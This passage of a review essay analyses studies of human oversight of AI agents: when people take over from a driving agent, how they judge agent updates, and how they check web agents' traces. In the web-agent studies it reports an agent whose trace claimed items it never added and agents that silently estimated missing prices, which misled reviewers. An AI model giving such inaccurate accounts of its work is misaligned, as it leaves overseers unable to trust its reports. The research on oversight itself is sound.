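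A score that better fits the team's argument would weight each moment by what is at stake. The weight could be the gap in value between the best and worst actions, as in HIGHLIGHTS, or the gain from a take-over under the rule above. Either would require trustworthy estimates of value, which are hard to get for an agent that misjudges its own situation.

There are more than eight trillion ways to pick five clips from a thousand, and scoring each set requires training new models on it. To search for the best set, Menkes and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts by scoring random sets of clips. In each generation it keeps some of the best sets, mixes clips from pairs of good sets, and adds some entirely new ones. If one set has a useful clip of the left lane and another has a useful clip of heavy traffic, a mixture may contain both. The scores improved over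 the generations, so the search worked, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people learn more from the winning set.

### The pilot and the main experiment

In the pilot, participants watched clips of one agent and then tried to pick it out among others that drove very differently. The clips came from a summary with the highest score, a middling score or a low score. Participants judged mainly by collisions. If the summary contained a crash, they associated the agent with other scenes of crashes, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes.

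XGBoost has no such tendency because it treats the seconds before a crash like any other rows of data. A summary can therefore score well and still mislead a viewer because one of its drives happens to end in a crash. Menkes and colleagues concluded that the scores may need extra rules of thumb to account for this. Pilot participants also felt that seven drives were too many, which is one reason the main experiment used five. With the simulator's default settings, a drive lasts up to 40 seconds and the agent makes one decision per second, so five drives would show at most 200 decisions.

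For the main experiment, the team created the fault by switching the agent from a well-trained policy to the crude one in the leftmost lane. Participants saw five drives with either a high or a low likelihood score, then answered ten questions. Each question showed two scenes of the agent driving, which paused after a while, and participants chose the one in which they would take over from the agent.

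Five of the questions had a right answer because one scene paused when the agent was about to act sub-optimally. The other five were controls without a clear right answer, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. On the scored questions, people who had seen high-scoring clips did better (n = 160, p = 0.02). They were also more likely to identify the agent's behaviour in the left lane as a reason to intervene.

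This result is promising because the team scored the clips without participants, and the high-scoring clips led to better choices about taking over. It is hard to tell how promising, because Menkes and colleagues plot the results but don't state either group's average, the effect size or the statistical test in the text. Someone who guesses on five such questions gets 2.5 right on average, and about one guesser in five gets at least four right. The high-scoring clips might have taught people a great deal about the agent, or they might have helped a few people get one more question right.

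### Better than what?

Menkes and colleagues report no group that answered the questions without seeing any clips. Suppose people who saw the high-scoring clips had chosen correctly 70% of the time, and people who saw the low-scoring clips 60%. If people without clips would have managed 65%, the high-scoring clips helped and the low-scoring ones did harm. If they would have managed 70%, the high-scoring clips added nothing, and the low-scoring ones caused the whole difference.

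Such harm is plausible. In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, clips from the start of play led people to prefer the weaker of two Pac-Man agents. Five drives of perfect behaviour in the right-hand lanes could reassure a viewer in the same way. People who see no clips might do well by common sense, since a car accelerating towards another looks dangerous to anyone.

Comparing against a low-scoring summary is also unrealistic, because nobody would deliberately choose one. The realistic alternative is a few drives picked at random, which would usually score between the low-scoring and high-scoring summaries. The pilot included a group with middling scores, but the main experiment did not, so the main experiment doesn't show that the genetic search is worth the effort.

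The simplest explanation for why the high-scoring clips worked is that they showed more of the left lane than the low-scoring clips did, but Menkes and colleagues do not describe what was in the clips.

Arguably, this is how the score should work, because no model can predict what the agent does in the left lane without examples from it. Searching for a high score therefore tends to bring in such examples, even if nobody knows about the fault. That is an advantage, but a much simpler rule, such as showing at least one drive in every lane, would also have found this fault. To tell whether the score adds anything, researchers would have to compare high-scoring and low-scoring summaries that show the left lane equally often. If the difference disappeared, they could use the simple rule instead.

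The collisions in the pilot suggest another explanation. An agent that only accelerates will tend to run into the car ahead. If the high-scoring clips happened to include a crash in the left lane, viewers may have remembered it and avoided that lane, and the other clips may have contributed little. The same bias could mislead viewers if the crash happened in a lane where the agent usually drives well.

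Menkes and colleagues do not say how many different summaries they used. They say participants saw "a summary" with a high or low score, which could mean one set of clips per group or several. If each group had only one, the experiment compared two particular sets of five drives. Besides their scores, the sets would differ in traffic, crashes and time spent in each lane, and any of these differences could have caused the result. Adding participants would not help, because they would all watch the same ten drives.

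This shortcut is common. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* also used one summary of each kind per task, chosen to preserve the pattern from the simulations. A stronger design would show each of, say, 20 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring summaries to four people. It would need the same 160 participants, and the analysis could separate the effect of the score from the peculiarities of any one set of clips.

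### What a choice between two scenes can measure

A forced choice has an advantage over asking people whether they would take over. Because people must pick exactly one scene in every pair, an explanation that only makes them more nervous cannot improve their results. Such an explanation could improve results based on the willingness ratings that Huang and colleagues collected.

Signal detection theory makes the point precisely. Under its usual assumptions, a person with sensitivity d′ picks the right scene out of two with probability

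Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. How readily she raises the alarm does not appear in the formula. The two supervisors in the earlier example, who both had a d′ of about 2, would therefore each choose correctly about 92% of the time, although one of them interrupts sound actions three times as often as the other.

The main experiment tests whether people can tell a risky scene from a safer one. Participants have to choose one of the two scenes even if they would take over in both or in neither, so the experiment cannot measure the trade-off that motivated the study, between missed interventions and unnecessary ones. Measuring it would require showing scenes one at a time and letting people decline to intervene.

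The study also leaves out the cost of a take-over. No participant took control of a car or faced a penalty for choosing to. In the termination setting, the right decision depends on c, h and how well the person drives, whereas in the scored questions the agent's sub-optimal action alone determines the correct answer. This simplification is reasonable when two scenes are shown side by side, since help is normally worth more in the scene with the fault. It would not be reasonable for a single scene. If the left lane is clear for a long way ahead, an accelerating car is at little risk, and the cost of a take-over may exceed its benefit.

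The scored questions may also have been easy to answer with a simple rule. The agent's fault appeared only in the left lane, so someone who always picked the left-lane scene over one in another lane would get full marks. That rule is useful for this agent, but a person could follow it without understanding what the agent does in that lane, and on a real drive she might take over every time the car entered it. Participants could even have learnt the rule during the test, because each question showed the agent driving before the pause. If the group shown low-scoring clips caught up this way, the experiment underestimates how much people learnt from the high-scoring clips.

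In real supervision, people also have to decide when to look closely. Menkes and colleagues made that choice for participants by stopping the scene just before the mistake, and traffic did not limit how long they had to decide.

### Take-overs in real time

Recordings of people intervening suggest that their timing depends on more than the agent's next action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks and take over as it learnt. The researchers then estimated how good each of the robot's actions was compared with the best one available. By this measure, the actions at which people stepped in were almost the same as those they let pass. People tended to take over when the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had begun to fall.

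The team turned this into a simple model in which the person intervenes with one probability if

V(s_t) − V(s_(t−k)) < δ

and with another probability otherwise. V estimates how promising the robot's situation is, k is how many steps the person looks back, and δ is how little progress she will put up with. When the researchers ranked six learning methods using simulated people who followed this model, they got the same order as with real people.

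A supervisor who waits for progress to stall would get no warning from the version of the highway agent that accelerates, because the car makes excellent progress until it meets another car. If the fault is that the car keeps slowing down, she would notice within seconds. Clips that show the left lane in advance should therefore help her more when the fault is acceleration, but Menkes and colleagues do not report this comparison.

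The people supervising the robot also made imperfect corrections: their actions after taking over were worse than those of a well-trained policy, and worse than those of people demonstrating the task. Menkes and colleagues allow for a flawed human driver in their equations, but the right answer in their experiment does not depend on how the participant would drive after taking over. The robot study is a limited guide to driving because it had only eight participants, their job was to help the robot learn, and a stuck robot can usually wait for help.

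Another approach is to show the supervisor what the agent is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five university students supervised agents while the screen showed the agent's predicted path. All had driving licences and video game experience, and they practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. The researchers told them to intervene only if the path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. A line on the road ahead is much quicker to read than a saliency map, so the worry that a driver has no time for explanations on the move applies less to it. But a path that covers only the next few seconds would not show her that the left lane is a problem before the car gets there.

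### The team's own caveats, and what followed

Menkes and colleagues describe their results as initial and claim only that the method "may be effective". They did not test the variance ratio or the value-reconstruction error on the take-over task, so nobody knows whether either would have chosen better clips. They also found that participants differed considerably in how they understood the agent and in what they considered good driving. Differing views of good driving are a problem for any study with a single right answer, because a cautious driver may want to take over from a car that is driving well according to the simulator's reward. They planned to try other domains and more realistic collaboration between people and agents.

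The team presented the experiment in *Trust me on this* at two 2024 workshops of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and no larger version seems to have appeared since. The European Commission's CORDIS page for the grant that funded the work, *Conveying Agent Behavior to People*, lists two publications, both from 2024, and neither repeats the driving study. The same group has continued to work on a related problem. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon tests which clips help people judge whether a change to an agent has improved it.

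Others have tested explanations while people and agents work together in real time, but not for deciding when to take over. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, compared forms of explanation and found no statistically significant gain in performance. Their preliminary data suggest that the benefit may depend on the person's expertise.

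## The study of accepting or rejecting an updated agent

People who supervise agents also have to judge changes to them. A driver who has learnt where her car drives badly can't rely on that knowledge after the manufacturer updates the software. If she can refuse updates, accepting one that makes the car drive worse is a missed intervention, and rejecting one that would have helped is an unnecessary intervention.

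People can be very bad at noticing a change by themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for old photographs with a face-recognition system that switched at random between two models. The older model returned 378 results per search on average, and the newer one returned 20. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search, and they were right 48.87% of the time. They said it was different in 57% of cases where it had changed and 62% of cases where it had not. The photograph usually changed between searches too, so participants could not easily tell whether different results came from the model or the photograph.

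Solomon, working with Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat, removed that difficulty by telling people about each update and showing most of them the old and new agents side by side in the same situation. Their experiment tested which situation to show.

### Five rounds of corrections

The agent moved around a grid that contained coloured balls, lava and a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. An agent that collected one blue and one green ball in 30 steps would score 4 + 2 − (30 × 0.1) = 3 points if it avoided red balls and lava, or 0 if one of those steps took it into lava.

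Participants learnt these rules, took a short quiz and played three practice games. In each of five rounds they watched the agent play, then reviewed its moves and named a better action wherever they disagreed. The team had trained six agents in advance, each with different weights for the balls, the lava and the steps. The system used the corrections to choose among these agents, not to train a new one. From those close to the current agent, it proposed the one that would have taken the participant's suggested actions most often across all corrections so far.

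This rule can easily propose a worse agent because it counts only the moves that the participant corrected. A candidate might fix nine bad moves but spoil several good ones that she had no reason to correct. It might also do well on the board she had watched but badly on others. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse.

Solomon recruited 308 people and analysed 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. It randomly assigned how each person would learn about the agent's updates. In the notice-only group, 69 people read that the agent had changed, and the new agent took over automatically. Everyone else watched clips of the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. Of these, 62 saw the board on which they had just given corrections, 76 saw a board drawn at random from a set of 18, and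 73 saw a contrast demonstration, which used the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

Contrast demonstrations developed from the method in *I Don't Think So*, which compares two separate agents. Its algorithm follows one agent through a game and checks at every step what the other would do. When they disagree, the second agent goes its own way for a few steps, and the algorithm measures how much the disagreement mattered:

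|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the situations the two agents have reached, and V puts both agents' estimates of how good a situation is on a common scale and adds them. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the disagreement score is zero. In the user study, 74 participants compared pairs drawn from three agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. For all three pairs, people chose the better agent significantly more often with these clips than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

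Solomon used the points system, not the agents' own estimates, to find the board with the greatest contrast. This avoids relying on an agent that misjudges its own situation, but it requires knowing exactly what the user wants.

The researchers marked each choice in two ways. A choice was correct locally if the participant kept the agent that scored higher on the board she had corrected, and correct across boards if she kept the agent with the higher average score on the 18 test boards. The random clips came from the same 18 boards. The team had selected these boards for variety and to reveal differences between the agents, so they are not a sample of typical boards.

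### Judging whether an update helped

Participants who saw the corrected board made the best local choices, significantly better than those who saw the board of greatest contrast (p = 0.04) or a random board (p < 0.0001). Across boards, the greatest-contrast group did best, significantly better than the corrected-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). These tests count every choice separately, although each person made several.

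The groups differed most when an update had made the agent worse across boards. The contrast group chose correctly in 72.7% of these cases and the same-board group in 42.0% (p = 0.0002). The percentages and the test statistic are consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69. The same-board group therefore accepted more than half of the harmful updates, which is worse than expected from choosing at random.

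Participants who saw the clips may have understood them. The system proposed the new agent partly because that agent agreed with corrections made on the board shown, so it was likely to look good there. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised the average across the test boards. At least 9% of updates therefore raised the score on the corrected board without raising the average. An accurate clip of the corrected board would encourage people to accept all of those updates.

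Solomon found that the contrast group also did slightly better than the same-board group on updates that helped across boards. This is good evidence that the contrast clips helped people distinguish good updates from bad ones. If the clips had helped people catch harmful updates merely by making them suspicious of every update, the contrast group should have rejected more of the helpful ones as well.

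Same-board clips were still better for someone who cares mainly about that board. When an update helped the agent on that board, 89.8% of the same-board group's choices were correct for it, compared with 77.7% of the contrast group's (p = 0.004). Which clip to show depends on where the person will use the agent. For example, the owner of a robot that will only clean one kitchen should see what the update does in that kitchen.

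A second experiment used FruitBot, an arcade game quite different from the gridworld. Solomon reports the same pattern in a 2026 talk abstract. Contrast clips helped people judge performance in new situations, mainly when an update was harmful, and same-board clips helped them check specific corrections.

People choosing between coding agents can watch them work in familiar situations. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, took recorded sessions from 16 users and replayed part of each with three different agents, while a simulated version of the user replied to them. Participants ranked the agents before and after the replays, without knowing which agent produced which replay. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve learnt that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. That is useful for similar work, but a single session could mislead them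 about other work. The study did not test whether the new rankings were more accurate.

### Accepting every update

Participants in the notice-only group made no choices, so their 65% figure measures how often the updates helped, not how well anyone judged them. A person who accepted every update without looking would get the same score. Solomon found that the contrast group's choices across boards beat this figure (p < 0.0001), which means that looking at the clips was better than accepting everything. No group judged the updates without clips, so the result doesn't show whether people judge better with clips than without them.

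To see how hard this baseline is to beat, let q be the share of helpful updates that a person accepts and r the share of harmful ones she rejects. If 65% of updates are helpful, the share of correct choices is

0.65q + 0.35r.

Accepting every update gives q = 1 and r = 0, for a total of 65%. To beat this, a person who rejects 72.7% of harmful updates, as the contrast group did, must accept more than 61% of the helpful ones. A person who rejects only 42.0% of harmful updates, as the same-board group did, must accept more than 77% of the helpful ones. Checking updates carefully can therefore give a lower total than accepting them all, if the person rejects too many helpful ones.

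The baseline would not be exactly 65% in the other groups. Only six agents are available, so the better a participant's current agent is, the fewer of the others would improve on it. People who choose well should therefore be offered more harmful updates in later rounds, and accepting every update would work less well for them. If an agent starts out bad, however, almost any change might help.

Counting correct choices also treats all mistakes alike. Rejecting an update that would have gained 0.1 points counts as much as accepting one that loses 5. The quality of the agent that participants ended up with reflects how large their mistakes were.

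### The final agent and the choice to delegate

After the five rounds, participants chose whether to play one more game themselves or let the agent play it, for a bonus of up to £1 in proportion to the score. This decision had a real consequence, unlike the choices in the driving study by Menkes and colleagues. But the five decisions about updates affected the bonus only if the participant later let the agent play, so participants who planned to play themselves had little financial reason to judge the updates carefully.

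| Group | Final agent's average score | Delegated to the agent | Agent's skill compared with own (1–7, 4 = same) | Overall satisfaction | "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 8.11 | 35% | 3.09 | not asked | not asked |
| Same board | not stated | 34% | 3.13 | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Random board | 9.02 | 30% | not stated | 4.61 | 4.47 |
| Greatest contrast | 9.77 | 47% | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.55 |

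The contrast group ended with significantly better agents than the random-board group (p = 0.037) and the notice-only group (p < 0.0001). The 1.66-point gap between the contrast and notice-only groups is larger than the benefit of the contrast clips alone, because the notice-only group could not refuse a bad update. The random-board group could refuse, and its agents were 0.75 points worse than the contrast group's, a difference of less than half the value of a green ball.

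The contrast group's agents also scored higher than the same-board group's, but Solomon reports that the difference was not significant, even though contrast clips led to much better decisions about harmful updates. In the talk abstract, Solomon says that both kinds of clip produced better final agents than random clips or a notice alone. The same-board group may have avoided a clearly worse result because people who accepted a bad update could still replace the agent in a later round. In a system with a single irreversible update, the same mistake would do more harm.

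The table gives the delegation percentages that fit Solomon's test statistics. The contrast group delegated significantly more often than the random-board group (p = 0.02). It did not delegate significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the notice-only group (p = 0.078), even with one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction.

The rate of delegation does not show whether people trust the right agents. Suppose 40% of participants have an agent that would outscore them. If half of all participants delegate, regardless of how good their agents are, 50% of the decisions will be right. If only 30% delegate in this way, 54% will be right, so the group that delegates less does better. If participants instead delegate in 80% of the cases where the agent is better and 30% of the cases where it is worse, the overall rate of delegation is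 50%, as in the first example, but 74% of the decisions are right.

A better sign is that people in the contrast group who delegated had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person who delegated would have a better agent than a randomly chosen person who did not about two times in three. Solomon found no such difference in the other groups. This suggests that the contrast clips helped people recognise when they had a good agent.

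The paper compares participants' decisions to delegate with the agent's score, but not with the gap between that score and the participant's own. It therefore doesn't show that they made the right decision about the bonus, because that depends on how well each participant would have played. A skilled player, for example, might have been right to keep the controls even when the agent was good. On average, participants rated the agent as less skilled than themselves. They may well have been right, since the team designed the task so that people could easily spot the agent's poor moves. If so, many of those who declined to delegate made the right choice.

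### Satisfaction and better decisions

Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw clips, averaging 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the board of greatest contrast and 4.61 for a random board. These ratings would give a developer choosing between the first two no reason to prefer the clips that help people reject harmful updates.

On one question, the result even went the other way, with the same-board group agreeing most strongly that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent's behaviour (p = 0.042 against each of the other two groups). They may have been right, because their clips did show what the corrections had changed in the place where they made them. But a person can know whether the agent did what they asked and still misjudge whether it is now better.

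Solomon suggests using both kinds of clip. The clip of the board people corrected would show them that the agent had responded to them, and the clip of the board with the greatest contrast would show them what else had changed. This seems sensible, though the two clips will sometimes make different agents look better, and the experiment does not show which clip people would believe. They may well find the clip of their own board more persuasive.

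### Does the contrast board give away the answer?

The researchers used the same points system to choose the contrast board and, later, to decide which agent was better. The board with the greatest score difference has more influence on the average than any other board, so the agent that wins on it will often be better overall. A participant could therefore do well by keeping whichever agent won in the clip, without learning anything more about either agent.

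The clip does not always favour the better agent. Suppose the new agent scores 8 points less than the old one on one of the 18 test boards and 0.2 points more on each of the others. It is worse on average, because it loses 8 points and gains only 3.4. The board of greatest contrast shows the new agent doing worse, whereas a board picked at random would make it look better 17 times out of 18. But if the new agent loses 6 points on one board and gains 0.5 on each of the others, it is better on average, because it gains 8.5 points on those other boards, and the board of greatest contrast is the only one that makes it look worse.

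Contrast clips are therefore good at revealing rare but serious failures, which a supervisor would usually want to know about. But they could also lead her to reject an agent that is better almost everywhere. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much worse a serious failure is than a series of small losses, which a simple average may not capture.

Solomon does not say whether the contrast board could be one of the 18 test boards. If it could, some participants saw one of the games that determined the correct answer. The random-board group always saw a test board and still chose less well, so seeing one was not enough to produce the contrast-board group's better choices.

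People still had to interpret the contrast clips, and they misjudged about a quarter of the harmful updates. A system that can find the board with the greatest score difference has already scored both agents on every board it searched, so it could simply show people the two average scores. No group in the experiment saw those averages, so nobody knows whether the clips would have helped people who already had them.

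Software could also decide whether to accept an update. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes a system that tests updates to an agent's skills and undoes those that fail. In a trial with 600 updates, half of them harmful, it missed 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly undid 8% of the others. Such a system depends on accurate records of correct behaviour. In another trial, the researchers recorded the faulty outputs of 60 skills as verified, and the system then blocked 31% of correct fixes. Letting it retire bad tests reduced this to 8%.

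### Finding a revealing board without the user's scoring rule

The case for asking a person is strongest when the system has no exact measure of what she wants. In the experiment, the researchers told participants exactly how many points everything was worth. A deployed system would not have such exact values for its user, so it could not calculate the board of greatest contrast in this way. If it did have them, it could train the agent on them and would have little need for her corrections.

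It could look for boards where the two agents behave differently. This requires no knowledge of preferences, but many of the differences would be trivial. It could instead use the agents' own estimates, as *I Don't Think So* does, but those are least reliable when the user most needs a revealing clip.

A more promising approach is to work with a range of preferences that the user might have. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this to help a robot learn what a person wants by asking which of two routes she prefers. It assumes that she scores a route by adding up features such as its length and the terrain it crosses, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The method samples sets of weights that fit her answers so far and plans the best route for each set. It also varies the surroundings, for example by changing grass to gravel, to find the pair of routes whose comparison would reveal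 most about her preferences.

A similar method could choose clips of an update. For each board b, the system would calculate the average, over all the weights w that the user might plausibly have, of

|w · (Φ_b(new) − Φ_b(old))|,

where Φ_b lists how many balls of each colour an agent collects on that board, how often it enters lava and how many steps it takes. The system would then show the board with the highest average. Her earlier corrections could help narrow down the weights.

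Suppose the system cannot tell whether the user likes or dislikes red balls, and assigns equal probability to weights of +2 and −2. On one board, the new agent collects two red balls, the old one collects none, and they otherwise play alike. The expected difference between their scores is zero, so the system has no basis for choosing between them. But the scores differ by 4 points whichever weight is correct, so the board gets a high score, and the user can see at once which agent she wants. Here the clip helps her make a choice that the system cannot make from its own numbers, and it does not give away the answer because the system doesn't have it. Solomon did not test clips chosen this way.

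The method would still miss anything not on the list of features. If the user objects to the agent blocking a doorway, but the system doesn't record doorways, it won't favour boards that show the problem.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) is relevant to how much a single board can reveal. It studies how to design a short "driver's test" that checks whether a robot acts as a person would want. The researchers proved that two carefully built environments can be enough to check the robot's behaviour across infinitely many others. Their proofs assume that the robot acts optimally according to some set of weights, so a tester can infer from a few actions what it will do elsewhere.

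The six agents in the gridworld come fairly close to this, since the team trained each one on its own weights for the same five features. An agent that walks through lava on one board probably gives lava little weight and can be expected to walk through it on others. The highway car in the study by Menkes and colleagues, however, drove well in three lanes and crudely in the fourth, so viewers could learn very little about its driving in one lane from a clip of another. Contrast clips may generalise less well for agents with such isolated faults, even if the system finds the most revealing situation to show.

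## Three studies of checking a web agent's work

Someone who asks a web agent to look up a price usually wants to check that one answer. Knowing how the agent behaves in general is of limited help, because websites differ, and an agent that read one correctly may misread the next. Summaries meant for checking an answer therefore describe a single run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such runs, each with 12 participants.

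All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a system from Microsoft Research in which an agent browses websites, runs code and edits files. Users can change the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions that can't be undone. They can also read the *trace*, a step-by-step record with the agent's reasons, summaries of groups of steps, and screenshots.

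### Small errors in long traces

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once, since people often leave an agent running while they do something else. They were free to correct it or try again. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical faults, and the rest went as follows:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
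| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items. The participant believed the trace, but the cart contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes under a heading it could already see. A record of an agent's actions doesn't list what it failed to do, so readers have to notice omissions themselves.

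The aquarium task went worst. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Only two people noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

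These figures combine the person's failures with the agent's, so they do not show how many errors people could have caught by reading more carefully. The study also tested only one format, so the trace may not have caused the failures. But participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked only at the final result unless something in it seemed odd, which is a poor way to catch a plausible estimate. Much of a typical trace is also irrelevant to the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by other web agents and found that a checker needed only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in an average run.

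The right answer was sometimes a matter of opinion. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was good enough, which would have counted as a missed intervention under a stricter marking scheme.

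### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, the team designed three ways to summarise a finished run. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order. The *citation* summary was a short text that justified the answer and briefly described the process, with links from underlined phrases to screenshots. The *specification*, which focused least on the process, listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that a family buying a museum membership would not bring guests.

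Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of these summaries, and could also open the full trace. They decided whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. Each person judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each format.

| Format | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time, all tasks |
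|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each format had its own tasks, so the specification's large lead over the flowchart rests on two wrong answers per format. If the flowchart's two wrong answers happened to contain subtler errors, it would have come last even if all three formats worked equally well. The team also decided, after running the study but before analysing the results, that "insufficient information" was an acceptable response to some of the tasks.

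The citation summary's lead over the flowchart is even weaker. People caught more wrong answers with the summary but also misjudged more right ones. If every misjudged right answer counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.0 for the citation summary and 1.1 for the flowchart, so there is no sign that the summary made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The specification did well on both kinds of answer, so it did more than make people suspicious. But participants took over two minutes longer with it and turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. Some found it confusing because they could not see how the requirements fitted into what the agent had done. Perhaps it worked partly because it was hard to use, which led people to check the full trace. A study that gave people the same amount of time with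 each format could test this.

Participants' preferences were broadly in line with their accuracy. On average, they ranked the specification first and the flowchart last among the three summaries. They liked the full trace least, but those who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the trace first.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". Another noted that the agent had started in a logical place and visited the right website.

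These remarks may have been true. An agent can choose the right website, open the right page and then read the wrong row of a table. A flowchart of this run looks the same as one of a successful run, because the error is within a step rather than in the order of the steps. How much a reasonable process should reassure people depends on how often failed runs have one too. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the probability that the answer is right only from 60% to 64%.

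The process is more informative when the agent has left out a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent, which was supposed to find reviews by parents, had never checked whether a reviewer had children. A flowchart can reveal that kind of mistake if readers have their own idea of which steps the task needs.

Supporting evidence reassured people in a similar way. Some accepted wrong answers because they saw a highlighted passage for every criterion they could think of, and several did not open all the screenshots when a claim had more than one. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other formats gave an unjustified impression of confidence.

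### The combined interface

The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. The interface placed the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. The interface also included a short citation-style summary, which most people ignored.

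The 12 participants were new. Each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original display, and two of the four answers in each set were wrong. The team balanced the order of the displays and which tasks were paired with each, which fixed the main weakness of the second study. Participants had about five minutes per task.

| | Original display | Combined interface |
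|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

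Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report the counts in the table, but they can be worked out from the reported percentages and averages. People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the original display. The whole gain of four percentage points in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the original display. The study does not rule out a real benefit, because 12 people are far too few to detect a difference this small. The effect on accuracy, measured by Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94.

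The time saving was clearest when people correctly rejected a wrong answer, at 41 seconds (g = −0.65). This would be a useful gain, but the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer (g = 0.85). This is a warning rather than a firm result, because there were 11 such judgements with each display and the interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The effect was also the largest of several the team calculated, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large.

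The result is worrying, though, because confidence stopped being a useful signal of whether an answer was right. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new interface, they were slightly less confident when it was right. Reviewers can look again or ask someone else when they feel unsure, but they have no reason to if a wrong answer feels as safe as a right one. Programmers who missed hidden defects in an agent's code were usually confident too.

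### False ticks and free use of the browser

The team wrote the summaries and annotations by hand so they could test designs quickly before building software to produce them. They followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when it was not.

In those cases the interface repeated the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. The specification is meant to separate what the task required from what the agent did, but a tick copied from the agent's account is not independent evidence that the requirement was met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the column of green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. An automated version might do better than their handmade one if it checked each requirement against the web pages, but worse if it summarised the trace, because the summary could add mistakes of its own.

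Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This probably made the two displays look more alike, since someone who looks up the price herself hardly needs either one. It also means the accuracy figures overstate how well people would do in everyday use, because several participants said they would not go to such trouble outside a study. Redoing the task would also leave little benefit in delegating it.

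### Later tests with evidence from the page

Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, automatically picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as working pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. In tests, it found 86% of the pages a checker needed. In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to supply the right answer when the agent's was wrong.

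The results resemble those of the third Magentic-UI study. The average time on tasks that people got right fell from 168 to 130 seconds (p < 0.001). Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29). On the agent's wrong answers, accuracy rose from 17 to 19 out of 28 (60.7% to 67.9%). People became much surer of their answers, with average confidence rising from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, but there was little evidence that they had become more accurate.

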